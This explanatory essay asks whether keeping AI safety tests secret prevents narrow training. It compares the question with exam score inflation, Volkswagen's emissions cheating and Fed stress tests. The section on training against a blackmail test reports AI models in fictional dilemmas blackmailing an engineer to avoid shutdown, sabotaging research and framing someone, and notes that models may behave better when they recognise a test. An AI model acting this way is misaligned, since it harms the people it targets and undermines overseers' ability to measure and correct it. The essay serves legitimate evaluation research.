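A model may learn to respond to the style of its practice prompts, which is easier than learning the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Practice prompts and test prompts often have a similar tone, length and layout, and a model can learn to refuse whenever it meets that combination. It would then pass the hidden test and still help a criminal who phrased the request differently. Developers can't use the hidden test to tell which of the two the model has learned, because the test prompts contain the same cues.

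A shifted test can. It measures the same construct, but its items differ from the original test, and from the training material, in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. Return to the model that writes cooking instructions, and suppose that its developer trains it on thousands of home-made questions about hot oil. The original test is mostly about frying. The shifted test asks about hot cake tins, steam and metal spoons left in a pan. These are the failure rates for two ways the training might turn out, with invented numbers:

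| Model | Original test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 40% |
| After learning a stock reply about utensils | 5% | 38% |
| After learning to think about heat | 5% | 8% |

The two trained models differ only on the shifted test, where the first has improved by 2 percentage points and the second by 32.

The top row matters because the shifted test may be harder to begin with. Without that row, an evaluator who saw failure rates of 5% on one test and 38% on the other might attribute the whole difference to narrow training, when 10 points were there from the start. The evaluator also needs some idea of what the developer trained on. If the home-made questions had included cake tins, the second test would have been as familiar as the first.

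The shift must also not change what the test measures, which is easier to arrange for puzzles than for safety. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a test built from ARC-style puzzles, notes that a new random seed produces new grids but not new rules. Its private set therefore uses new rules, and the team checked by computer that they were new. None of 400 existing solution programs worked on the candidate puzzles. The team also ran each candidate's own solution on all 1,920 public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and removed six candidates that matched an old one. Nobody has a program that can certify that a moral dilemma is new, or that it tests the same virtue as the last one.

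### An unfamiliar set of games

ARC Prize also made a large change to its test in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The 25 public games are only a demonstration, and the 110 private ones mostly work differently. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the same model had scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

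The new test differs in too many other ways to show that the earlier scores were mostly the result of narrow training. It requires exploration and planning, and the scoring is severe, since a model that needs ten times as many moves as a fairly good human player gets 1% for that level. Comparing the public and private games doesn't settle the question either, because the designers made the private games harder on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

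The low scores were also partly due to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, later scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one (EconoTimes, 2026). The launch scores therefore did not show a fixed limit on what AI models could do with unfamiliar games.

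A smaller experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* is easier to interpret because it has a baseline. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tried them on public games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the score was 0% with or without it. Neither game was among the original three, so the result looks more mixed than ARC Prize's conclusion that performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Some of what the researchers had built was general, but the score on one new game didn't predict the score on another.

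ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the reasoning behind a narrow response. The models kept interpreting unfamiliar games as versions of ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. They chose their moves on that basis, even though the resemblance was often only visual.

### Training against a blackmail test

The most relevant safety evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In earlier research at Anthropic, some AI models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new study used three such tests, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Each is a "honeypot", which gives the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

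The researchers first tried what a developer facing a hidden test might do. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios structured like those in the test, kept responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. This only reduced the failure rate to 15%. They then generated better responses by instructing the model to think carefully about its values, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses explained why the model was refusing to misbehave, and training on them reduced the failure rate to about 3%.

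They also tried very different material. In the "difficult advice" data, a human user with an ethical problem asks the model what to do. The model has no tools and faces no temptation of its own. The table compares the results and gives the amount of training material in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training material | Amount | Failure rate on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
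| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two models look equally safe on the honeypots alone. The researchers then ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which served as a shifted test because it looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on the similar scenarios did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures. Most of the improvement it produced on the honeypots was therefore specific to tests like them.

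The model trained on advice had never practised resisting bait, so even the honeypots were unlike its training. Its low failure rate on them is good evidence that it had learned something general. Anthropic got a similar result by training a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs. Few if any of these texts resembled the test, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

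The advice data and the similar scenarios differed in the quality of their answers as well as in their subject, so the difference in subject may not fully explain why the advice data worked better. The last step in preparing the advice data was to have Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. When the researchers skipped that step, the failure rate was 19%, barely better than with no training at all. The similar scenarios were prepared differently, and we don't know how well they would have done on the shifted test with equally good answers.

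Anthropic's released models offer some support, but it is weaker because the models differ in many ways. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial honeypots, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots.

Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly on a particular jailbreak when that jailbreak is the whole problem, since a narrow fix is enough. They object to training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test because they see the test as a sample of a much broader failing. Such training could make the test stop detecting the failing while leaving most of it in place. So whether a gain counts as earned depends partly on what people want to infer from the score. The same training could justify the claim that a model resists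 one known trick but be useless as evidence that it behaves ethically.

### Changing one detail

Changing a name can be enough to shift a test. Kutasov and colleagues ran the research-sabotage scenario with the AI character named Claude, then with randomly chosen names. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under the other names, even though an AI's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The researchers suspect that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character, and that under another name the model fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave.

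This matters because businesses often rename the AI assistants they use. A secret test that always called the model Claude would underestimate how often it misbehaves for those businesses, and new scenarios that kept the name would have the same flaw.

MLCommons compared ordinary prompts with jailbreak prompts, and most systems got a lower grade under attack. This result is harder to interpret because the attacks were deliberately difficult, so even a system whose safety training had worked well would probably have got a lower grade. Changing the name doesn't make the scenario any harder, so it isolates the cue much better. Even then, a model may also behave better on one version because it recognises that version as a test, which Anthropic has been unable to rule out in its later simulated audits.

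Anthropic could measure what each kind of training had changed because it had the model from both before and after the training. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot make that comparison unless the developer agrees to supply an earlier version. Without one, the evaluator can compare models from different developers, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer models with older ones. If one model does far better than its rivals on the original test but no better on the shifted one, its advantage is probably specific to the original test.

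## What happened when other fields kept their tests secret?

Schools, carmakers and banks were preparing for high-stakes tests long before AI developers were. American states have used exam results to reward and punish schools. Carmakers must meet emissions limits before they can sell a new model, and large banks must hold more capital if they do badly in an annual test by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Schools usually didn't know the questions in advance, and banks didn't know exactly how the Federal Reserve calculated their losses. But carmakers knew almost everything about their test until 2015.

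### A familiar exam and an unfamiliar one

When exam scores rise by more than pupils' command of the subject, education researchers call the excess score inflation. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, measured it among third-grade pupils (aged eight or nine) in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice exam (Test C), then switched to a similar one (Test B). The typical school's maths score dropped by about half a school year when the exam changed, and had climbed back by 1990.

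The published results therefore looked like a recovery. But when the researchers gave the old exam to 840 pupils in 36 schools in 1990, the typical school scored about four months of schooling lower than in 1986. They also gave groups of pupils a second test to compare with their Test B results. The table shows the differences in maths, in months of schooling.

| Second test | How it differed from Test B | Pupils | Result compared with Test B |
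|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | Other questions in the same style | 136 | 1 month lower |
| Alternative test | Similar content, other question formats | about 700 | 7 months lower |
| Test C | The district's old exam | about 750 | 7 months lower |

The parallel form corresponds to a fresh draw of hidden items. Pupils did almost as well on it as on the official exam, so a district that had kept its questions perfectly secret would probably have published similarly misleading scores. In the earlier notation for AI tests, S and T were nearly equal, and only a different kind of test revealed the inflation.

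The district used an off-the-shelf exam, so some teachers may have seen its questions in earlier years. Results on the parallel form suggest that this mattered little, but pupils took it a few weeks after the official exam, and the extra practice could have masked a small advantage from knowing the questions. Pupils might also have found the alternative test's open-ended questions harder regardless of how they had been taught, so the researchers compared it with Test B in two other districts that didn't use Test B for high-stakes testing. Those districts served as the baseline, like the "before training" row in the cooking example.

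Reading scores were less consistent. Pupils were three months behind on the alternative test, but the typical pupil did about as well on Test C as on Test B.

### New questions every year in Texas

Texas wrote new questions for its state exam each year. The results affected whether pupils could graduate, how the state judged teachers and principals, and in some cases what those staff earned. The state published the questions after each sitting, but the next year's were very similar in format and content. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state exam's results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam taken by a sample of pupils, with no consequences for them or their schools.

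Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state exam, depending on pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations. Black and Hispanic pupils in Texas appeared to be catching up with white pupils on the state exam, but the national results did not confirm this.

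Some of the improvement in Texas was real. Fourth-grade pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on the national maths exam from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than pupils in the country as a whole, although they gained even more on the state exam. Score inflation and real learning can therefore happen together, and a large gain on the official test doesn't show how much of it came from each.

Kentucky had a similar discrepancy between 1992 and 1994, when its fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state exam but fell slightly on the national one (Education Week, 2008). In a much broader comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that state results improved faster than national ones by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years from 2009 to 2024. At a steady rate, that gap would reach 0.1 in four years, compared with 0.18 for white fourth-graders' reading in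 Texas. State and national exams cover somewhat different material, so the gap isn't a direct measure of inflation.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, by a critic of this research, disputes that high stakes cause score inflation and attributes it to cheating by educators instead. It calls the supporting evidence thin and objects that the 1991 study did not identify its district or tests. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Texas, where the comparison used public data. Cheating could explain part of the Texas gap, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cases there. It explains the unnamed district's results less convincingly, because teachers who only leaked the answers to Test B would not have helped their pupils on the parallel form.

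### What teachers could predict

Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that inflating scores requires some knowledge of the coming test, so the problem is predictability. Teachers can inflate scores without seeing the questions if they can predict the content, the format or how examiners will award marks.

*“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) looked for signs of this practice in individual exam questions from three states. State standards list what pupils should learn, but the exams tested some standards year after year and consistently left out others. Pupils did better on questions about the standards that had made up more of earlier exams. Jennings and Bearak infer that teachers had concentrated on those standards. The evidence is only suggestive, because examiners may also have favoured standards that were easier to learn or to write questions about. In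 any case, teachers could learn from old papers which standards recurred, even if the state kept the next exam secret.

In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) distinguish two ways of exploiting such patterns. One is reallocation, which means moving teaching time towards topics the exam emphasises. Suppose algebra and geometry matter equally, but algebra accounts for 80% of the marks. A school teaches more algebra and less geometry, and its pupils gain 20 points in algebra and lose 10 in geometry. The exam score rises by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 points, while a score that weighted the subjects equally would rise by only 5. The pupils' progress in algebra is real, and the exam score is inflated only as a measure of maths as a whole.

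Coaching exploits details that don't matter outside the exam. Koretz and Béguin found an example in a guide to the Massachusetts maths exam. Pythagoras's theorem lets a pupil calculate the third side of a right-angled triangle, but examiners usually choose triangles whose sides are whole numbers, so the guide advised pupils to remember the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who does so can answer a new question correctly without understanding the theorem, much as a model might learn to refuse anything written in the style of a safety test.

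### Questions added as a check

A low-stakes exam such as NAEP can expose score inflation because teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. NAEP also gives different pupils different questions, so it can cover more of a subject than one pupil would have time for. But Koretz and Béguin list several drawbacks. A suitable second exam often doesn't exist, its scores are usually on a different scale, and pupils may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result. Comparing gains over several years reduces this last problem, because a constant lack of effort lowers scores every year.

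One proposal is to put "audit items" into the high-stakes exam itself. A content audit item tests something that the exam normally leaves out. A style audit item tests the usual content in an unfamiliar way, for instance by asking about a triangle whose side lengths aren't whole numbers. If pupils improve much more on the ordinary questions than on the audit items, the official score is probably inflated.

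It is hard to decide when to add audit items to an exam. Examiners who include them from the first year learn how difficult they were before anyone had coached for the exam. But they don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers can study the audit items along with everything else. Examiners who wait can read the coaching guides and design audit items to expose particular tricks, but they have no results from before the coaching began. They can partly replace that baseline by giving both the audit items and the ordinary questions to pupils somewhere else, provided those pupils would have found them about as difficult. A compromise is to add some audit items at the start and others later.

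Koretz and colleagues tried the method in three mathematics exams where earlier research had found score inflation, and reported the results in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016). The audit items often worked as expected, even though the design of the trials made inflation harder to detect. This is encouraging evidence that a modest number of unfamiliar questions can help correct the impression given by a familiar exam.

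### Volkswagen's cars on the road

The American emissions test was much easier to predict than a school exam. A car sat on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds, covering about 11 miles in 31 minutes. The limits were public too. Volkswagen could therefore write its test-detecting software without guessing anything.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. The engineers' 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, gave the following results.

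| Car | Emissions on the road |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route |

The BMW was also driven on real roads, where hills and traffic demand more of a car than a gentle laboratory schedule does, and it mostly stayed within the limit. That made it harder to attribute the excess to driving conditions.

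Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update in December 2014 and told regulators that this would solve the problem. California's Air Resources Board then tested the updated cars in the laboratory with a new schedule that ran one part of the official test repeatedly. Emissions rose as the test went on, even though the exhaust system was hot enough to control them. The new schedule was the equivalent of a style audit item, because it put familiar parts of the drive in an unfamiliar sequence.

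The regulators also had strong leverage over Volkswagen. They refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it could explain the results, and in early September 2015 the company admitted installing the software. On 18 September the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of violating the law in about 482,000 cars in the United States.

A week later, the EPA told all carmakers that it would add tests to look for such software, under any driving conditions a car could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. It declined to say what the tests would be. The limits and the ban on test-detecting software remained public, so only the choice of driving conditions was secret. An honest carmaker could prepare by building a car that stayed within the limits in all normal driving, which was what the agency wanted.

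The European Union did something similar with less secrecy. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The rules set out what counts as a valid trip, but weather and traffic make every trip different. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, which was generous but still far below what the Jetta had emitted.

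### The Federal Reserve's hidden models

The Federal Reserve's stress test estimates how much large banks would lose in an imaginary recession. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed publishes the scenario, then uses its own mathematical models to estimate each bank's losses on its loans and investments. Since 2020, the result has helped determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses.

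For years the Fed published only general descriptions of these models. From 2019 it added more detail, including typical loss rates for different groups of loans, but still withheld the full equations. Banks could make reasonable guesses from these figures, their own models and their results in previous years. The Fed gave two main reasons for secrecy. If a bank knew the equations, it could move into assets whose risks the equations underestimated, and so improve its result without becoming safer. Banks might also replace their own judgement with the Fed's models, and then all make the same mistakes.

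Leitner and Williams analyse this choice in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their theoretical model, revealing the Fed's method leads to gaming, but hiding it can discourage banks from making socially useful investments because they are afraid of failing. An invented example illustrates the second effect. Suppose a bank is considering a new kind of business loan. It will earn $10 million if the regulator's model treats the loans as acceptable, but lose $20 million if the model rejects them and the bank has to raise capital in a hurry. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected profit in millions of dollars is

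10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

which is positive only if p is more than two-thirds. A bank that puts the chance at 60% won't lend, even though the regulator would probably have approved. If the regulator relaxes the test until the chance is 80%, the expected profit becomes $4 million and the bank will lend. But an easier test also lets through some loans that the stricter one would have caught.

Leitner and Williams find that a regulator can solve the problem of underinvestment by making a secret test easier in this way, but that revealing some information may still be better. One example is when banks have a high appetite for risk, since secrecy works by making banks cautious and presumably achieves less with those willing to gamble anyway. Another is when a shortage of capital would do relatively little damage, since gaming the test then does less harm. The regulator can also disclose part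 of what it knows, which may be better than revealing everything or nothing.

An earlier American stress test shows another danger of publication. In 2001, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, wrote its model into a public regulation. Both companies passed the test until shortly before the government had to take them over in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator had never updated the model's equations as the mortgage market changed. The difficulty of revising a formal public rule mattered more here than the companies' knowledge of the model. A regulator could publish a model in a form that was easier to change, but banks that had arranged their business around it would still have reason to resist revisions.

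Keeping the models secret doesn't help if the scenario is badly chosen. Rising interest rates helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, but the Fed's main scenarios in the preceding years had combined recessions with very low rates. The bank had not yet taken the Fed's test, which would mainly have measured its resilience to a different kind of trouble. In 2024 the Fed ran additional scenarios that did not affect capital requirements, including sudden pressure on banks' funding. Banks gained little by preparing for these scenarios, which made them similar to a low-stakes audit exam.

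In December 2024 banking associations and business groups sued the Fed, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the models and scenarios that determine what banks must do. In October 2025 the Fed's Board proposed to publish the models in full and to seek comments each year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. Supporters argued that outside experts would find mistakes and that banks deserved to understand the rules they had to meet. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal, warning that it would make the test easier to game and slower to adapt. In February 2026 the Board decided to keep banks' existing capital requirements from the test until 2027, giving it time to consider the comments before using the models to set new ones.

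The case for openness is stronger if the regulator can keep changing the scenario. A bank that knows the equations can calculate its own result if it also knows the next recession, but otherwise it still has to prepare for several possibilities. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the scenario is a better key than the model because the Fed can replace it every year. But the scenarios have to vary enough. If every one were a recession with falling interest rates, they would soon be as predictable as the Massachusetts triangles.

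### What carries over to AI models

MLCommons' reserve prompts serve the same purpose as the parallel form in the 1991 study, so they can't reveal whether a model was trained on the style of the official prompts. An AI evaluator needs audit items to detect that. Evaluators have an advantage over school examiners because a given version of a model, unlike a student, doesn't change between tests, so they can give it both tests as many times as necessary. A comparison group like the two districts that had not prepared for Test B is harder to find. Rival models can help, as the BMW did, but all of them may have trained for the same benchmark.

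Low-stakes tests probably offer less protection in AI than in schools. The school day has a fixed length, so teachers who prepare pupils for one exam have less time for another. A developer can generate practice material for several tests at once and add it to the training data, which may cost little compared with the rest of training. If journalists or customers began quoting a low-stakes test's results, developers would have a reason to train for it too.

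The EPA's approach suits AI better in principle than in practice. An evaluator can open an ordinary account and use the version of a model that the public gets, just as anyone could buy a Volkswagen and drive it to work. But few people outside an AI company know what its users normally ask, whereas a driver knows roughly what normal driving is like. An instrument can also measure nitrogen oxides, the pollution that the law aims to limit, in grams, while a grader has to judge whether an answer about medicines is dangerous. And the EPA could keep Volkswagen's new cars off the market until it got an explanation, but most AI evaluators depend on developers' cooperation.

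The timing of the Fed's stress tests would be fairly easy to copy. The Fed has traditionally used banks' balance sheets from the end of December and published the final scenario in February, so a bank could not rearrange its loans to suit the scenario. An AI developer could likewise commit to a finished model before the evaluator chose the test items, or even before anyone had written them. The evaluator would still need to check that the submitted model was the one the developer meant to release, because a developer can switch model versions in moments, whereas banks' loans leave records that supervisors can inspect over many months.

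## Does hiding what is tested make developers train more broadly?

The EPA's secret driving conditions gave carmakers a reason to build cars that were clean in all normal driving. Some people hope for the same effect in AI. If an evaluator hides only the test items, the developer can still train for the distribution they are drawn from. Hiding the distribution too might give the developer a reason to train for more kinds of request, which would lower D, the failure rate in deployment.

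Hiding what is tested departs from Kerckhoffs's principle because it makes part of the mechanism secret. One argument for hiding it is that a developer who is unsure what the test covers has to prepare for everything it might cover. This is also a reply to the objection that the developer will eventually guess the test distribution, since the guessing itself leads to broader preparation.

### Telling a developer only that it failed

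Jono (2024) argued for keeping safety tests secret in *Closed-Source Evaluations*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The post's motto is "Public tripwires are no tripwires", where a tripwire is a test that warns people when a model is dangerous. Jono was thinking mainly of interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal workings for things like signs of deception. If a developer trains a model until such a tool no longer flags it, the model may only have become harder to interpret, and the developer may sincerely believe that it is safe.

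Jono proposed that trustworthy evaluators buy up new tools, keep them secret and use them only to test the most advanced models. The evaluators would tell a developer that its model had failed, but not what it had failed at, so the developer would have to look for the fault and might find others in the process. AILuminate, by contrast, has a grade for each of its 12 hazards, so a developer with one bad grade can train on that hazard alone.

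In the comments, one reader objected that evaluators are too weak compared with the leading AI companies to announce a failure without giving details, and that doing so would require regulation "with serious teeth". Another suggested "eval test set" as a clearer name, and Jono agreed. But an ordinary held-out test set hides only the items, while the post proposes hiding the method as well.

A developer who receives only a verdict also cannot recognise a false alarm, and AILuminate's automatic grader often flags harmless responses. *Closed-Source Evaluations* leaves open who would monitor the evaluators. Jono bets that monitoring them would be easier than inventing interpretability tools that still work after developers have trained against them.

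### Two ways to spend ten days

Uncertainty about what is tested might lead developers to train more broadly. Suppose a developer has ten days to work on its kitchen model and is choosing between two plans. Cooks ask about frying and baking equally often, and each extra day on a topic helps less than the one before.

| Plan | Pass rate on frying | Pass rate on baking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
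| Ten days on frying | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Five days on each | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the developer knows that the test covers only frying, it will spend ten days on frying and score 90%, even if the questions are secret. But cooks will get a safe answer 65% of the time.

Now suppose the evaluator hides the topic too, and the developer thinks frying and baking are equally likely. Ten days on frying would give it an expected score of 65%, and five days on each would give it 80%. It therefore divides its time, even if every question on the hidden test is about frying.

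### A game between an evaluator and a developer

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this idea as a mathematical game between an evaluator and a developer. A "task" is anything that produces a score, from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. Each task has a social relevance, which might be the probability that people will need a model to do it. The evaluator wants the best average performance over all tasks, weighted by relevance, while the developer wants the highest published score.

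Neither side knows every task. The developer may know of some that the evaluator doesn't, perhaps from its own private tests, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. After the developer builds a model, the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the result.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer's score depends only on those tasks, so neglecting everything else doesn't lower it. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such list there are circumstances in which the developer's best choice is not the best for society. To show this, they take a model that isn't the best on the list and imagine that it excels at an extra task that matters more than the whole list. This is a worst case, and published tests needn't always fail so badly. Training for a listed task can also help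 with unlisted ones, as it did with Anthropic's "difficult advice" data.

If the evaluator instead keeps its list of tasks secret, draws one at random and uses the result as the score, the developer's best response is to maximise its average performance over all the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This gives it a reason to work even on tasks the evaluator has never heard of, if it thinks they might be tested.

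Keeping the list of tasks secret matters more for how broadly developers train than drawing tasks from it at random. A developer who knew the list but not the draw would train for the average of the tasks on it. If the list is secret, a developer who cares only about its expected score will train the same way whether the evaluator uses one task or all of them. The draw matters when the evaluator repeats the test, because using fewer tasks reveals less of the list.

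### How good the developer's guess has to be

Write μ for the social relevance of the tasks and π for the developer's belief about which ones the evaluator will use, both as probability distributions. The regret is the amount by which the developer's model falls short of the best possible average performance. Truong and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)

where TV is the total variation distance and B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. If the developer's belief matches social relevance exactly, the distance is zero and it builds the best possible model. If the distance is 0.05, the regret is at most 0.2B, or 20 points on a scale where B is 100.

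The guarantee is useless once the distance exceeds one quarter, because the formula then allows a regret larger than B. Regret can't exceed B anyway, since exchanging one model for another can't change the score on any task, or the weighted average, by more than B. Even the simple kitchen test that overrepresented frying was 0.2 away from what real cooks asked. If a developer's belief were that far off, the guarantee would only limit regret to 0.8B.

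The factor of four is larger than it needs to be. Under its own belief, the developer's model does at least as well as the socially best one, so

regret ≤ Σ [μ(f) − π(f)] × [best model's score on f − developer's model's score on f]

where the sum runs over all tasks f. The second bracket always lies between −B and B. The sizes of the first add up to twice the total variation distance, so the regret is at most 2B × TV. This is a better guarantee, but it too is empty once the distance reaches one half. In practice the larger difficulty is that nobody outside the company can measure what its developers believe.

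### Learning from repeated tests

A score based on one task depends heavily on luck, so an evaluator who wants a stable ranking has to use several tasks. But in the repeated version of the game, the evaluator reveals the tasks after each round, and the developer learns what kinds of tasks are on the list.

Suppose there are F possible tasks and the developer has seen m of the evaluator's draws. Truong and colleagues assume that it began with the right belief and has been adjusting it towards what it has seen. They find that

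regret ≤ 4Bm/(m + F)

With 1,000 tasks and 10 shown in each round, the limit grows like this:

| Rounds completed | Tasks shown | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.04B |
| 10 | 100 | 0.36B |
| 20 | 200 | 0.67B |
| 33 | 330 | 0.99B |
| 34 | 340 | 1.01B |

The guarantee no longer limits regret after about 33 rounds, which is less than eight months for a weekly leaderboard. Showing one task per round would extend it to about 333 rounds, while using the sharper factor of two would extend the original 33 rounds to 100. These figures come from worst-case bounds, so the actual regret may be much smaller.

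The result also depends on how slowly the developer changes its beliefs. The proof gives the developer's original belief the same weight as F observations, which is 1,000 observations when there are 1,000 tasks. If the original belief counted for only 100 observations, the guarantee would disappear in the fourth round.

In the kitchen example, the developer should spend all ten days on frying once it thinks the chance of a frying test is more than 80%. At exactly 80%, the expected score from doing so is 40 + 50 × 0.8 = 80, the same as from dividing its time between frying and baking. Suppose the developer starts by thinking the two tests are equally likely, and gives that guess the weight of two past tests, one on each topic. Four frying tests in a row would raise its estimate of the chance of another to five-sixths, which is above 80%.

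### Adding new tasks

An evaluator can counteract this learning by changing the list. In the version of the game with corrections, the evaluator finds a neglected area each round and moves a fixed share of the test's weight towards it. If the share is 10%, the effect of the original bias halves in about seven rounds. Some bias remains because each correction concentrates on one neglected area and its neighbours.

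Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They analysed how 48 AI models had answered its questions and found eight underlying skills. In the simulation, the evaluator knew 90 of 400 tasks, and those 90 drew on only four of the skills. The developer had a limited training budget to divide among all eight. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer trained for those four skills, and publishing more tasks of the same kind didn't help. When the evaluator kept its tasks secret, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had plenty of tasks to practise on came close to the best possible result.

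They then ran the test for 200 rounds. Without corrections, the harm from the developer's learning kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. With corrections of 10% or 20% per round, the harm rose at first and then fell. Total harm differed by a factor of about 90 across the settings they plotted, and was greatest when the evaluator showed many tasks and corrected the list slowly. They say many benchmarks do this by default.

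The simulated developer followed the theory's rules, so the simulation can't show whether real companies would train more broadly. It does suggest that evaluators need to update their tests as well as keep them secret, and they tend to update slowly. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year.

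Finding the gaps may be harder in safety than in other fields. Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators could learn from audits and from users' reports of failures. In their illustration, users complain more often about worse failures, but someone who gets a model's help with a crime is unlikely to report it.

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) proposes removing the advantage of narrow training instead of hiding what is tested. It proves that ordinary leaderboards generally have no stable outcome, because a developer can always gain by specialising just enough to overtake a close rival or by cutting back when the effort is no longer worthwhile. Like Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, it suggests giving every model the same practice before the test, after which further specialisation brings very little. In its case study, once every model had received 3,000 training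 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. This method suits rankings better than safety tests of a particular product.

### Speeding drivers

The economist Lazear (2006) studies a similar choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, which compares an examiner who can't test everything with police who can't patrol every road. The best policy depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor. When learning is hard, Lazear recommends announcing exactly what the exam will cover.

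Suppose there are ten roads, enough police to watch two of them, and a $200 fine for speeding. If the police keep their positions secret, a speeding driver has a one in five chance of being caught on any road, so speeding costs $40 on average. The table shows where two drivers would obey the limit.

| Value of speeding on a road | Secret patrols | Announced patrols |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | All ten roads | Two roads |
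| $60 | No roads | Two roads |

Secrecy works much better than an announcement for the driver who gains little by speeding, but worse for the driver who gains more. For an AI developer, the equivalent gain is the money saved by not fixing a hazard. A secret test could get the developer to fix many hazards at once if a fix takes only a batch of synthetic training data. But if each fix is expensive and the developer thinks a test for that hazard is unlikely, it may fix none.

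Doubling the fine would make secret patrols effective for both drivers. An evaluator who can block a model's release therefore has a stronger case for keeping its test distribution secret than one who can only publish a poor grade. This is another reason to take the comment about regulation with teeth seriously.

The police can also combine secrecy and announcement. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) found that occasional random crackdowns can be part of the best monitoring strategy, and traffic data from the Belgian police supported their theory. An AI evaluator could similarly announce which hazard it will test intensively this year, but not which it will test next.

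### Hidden weights and the taste for risk

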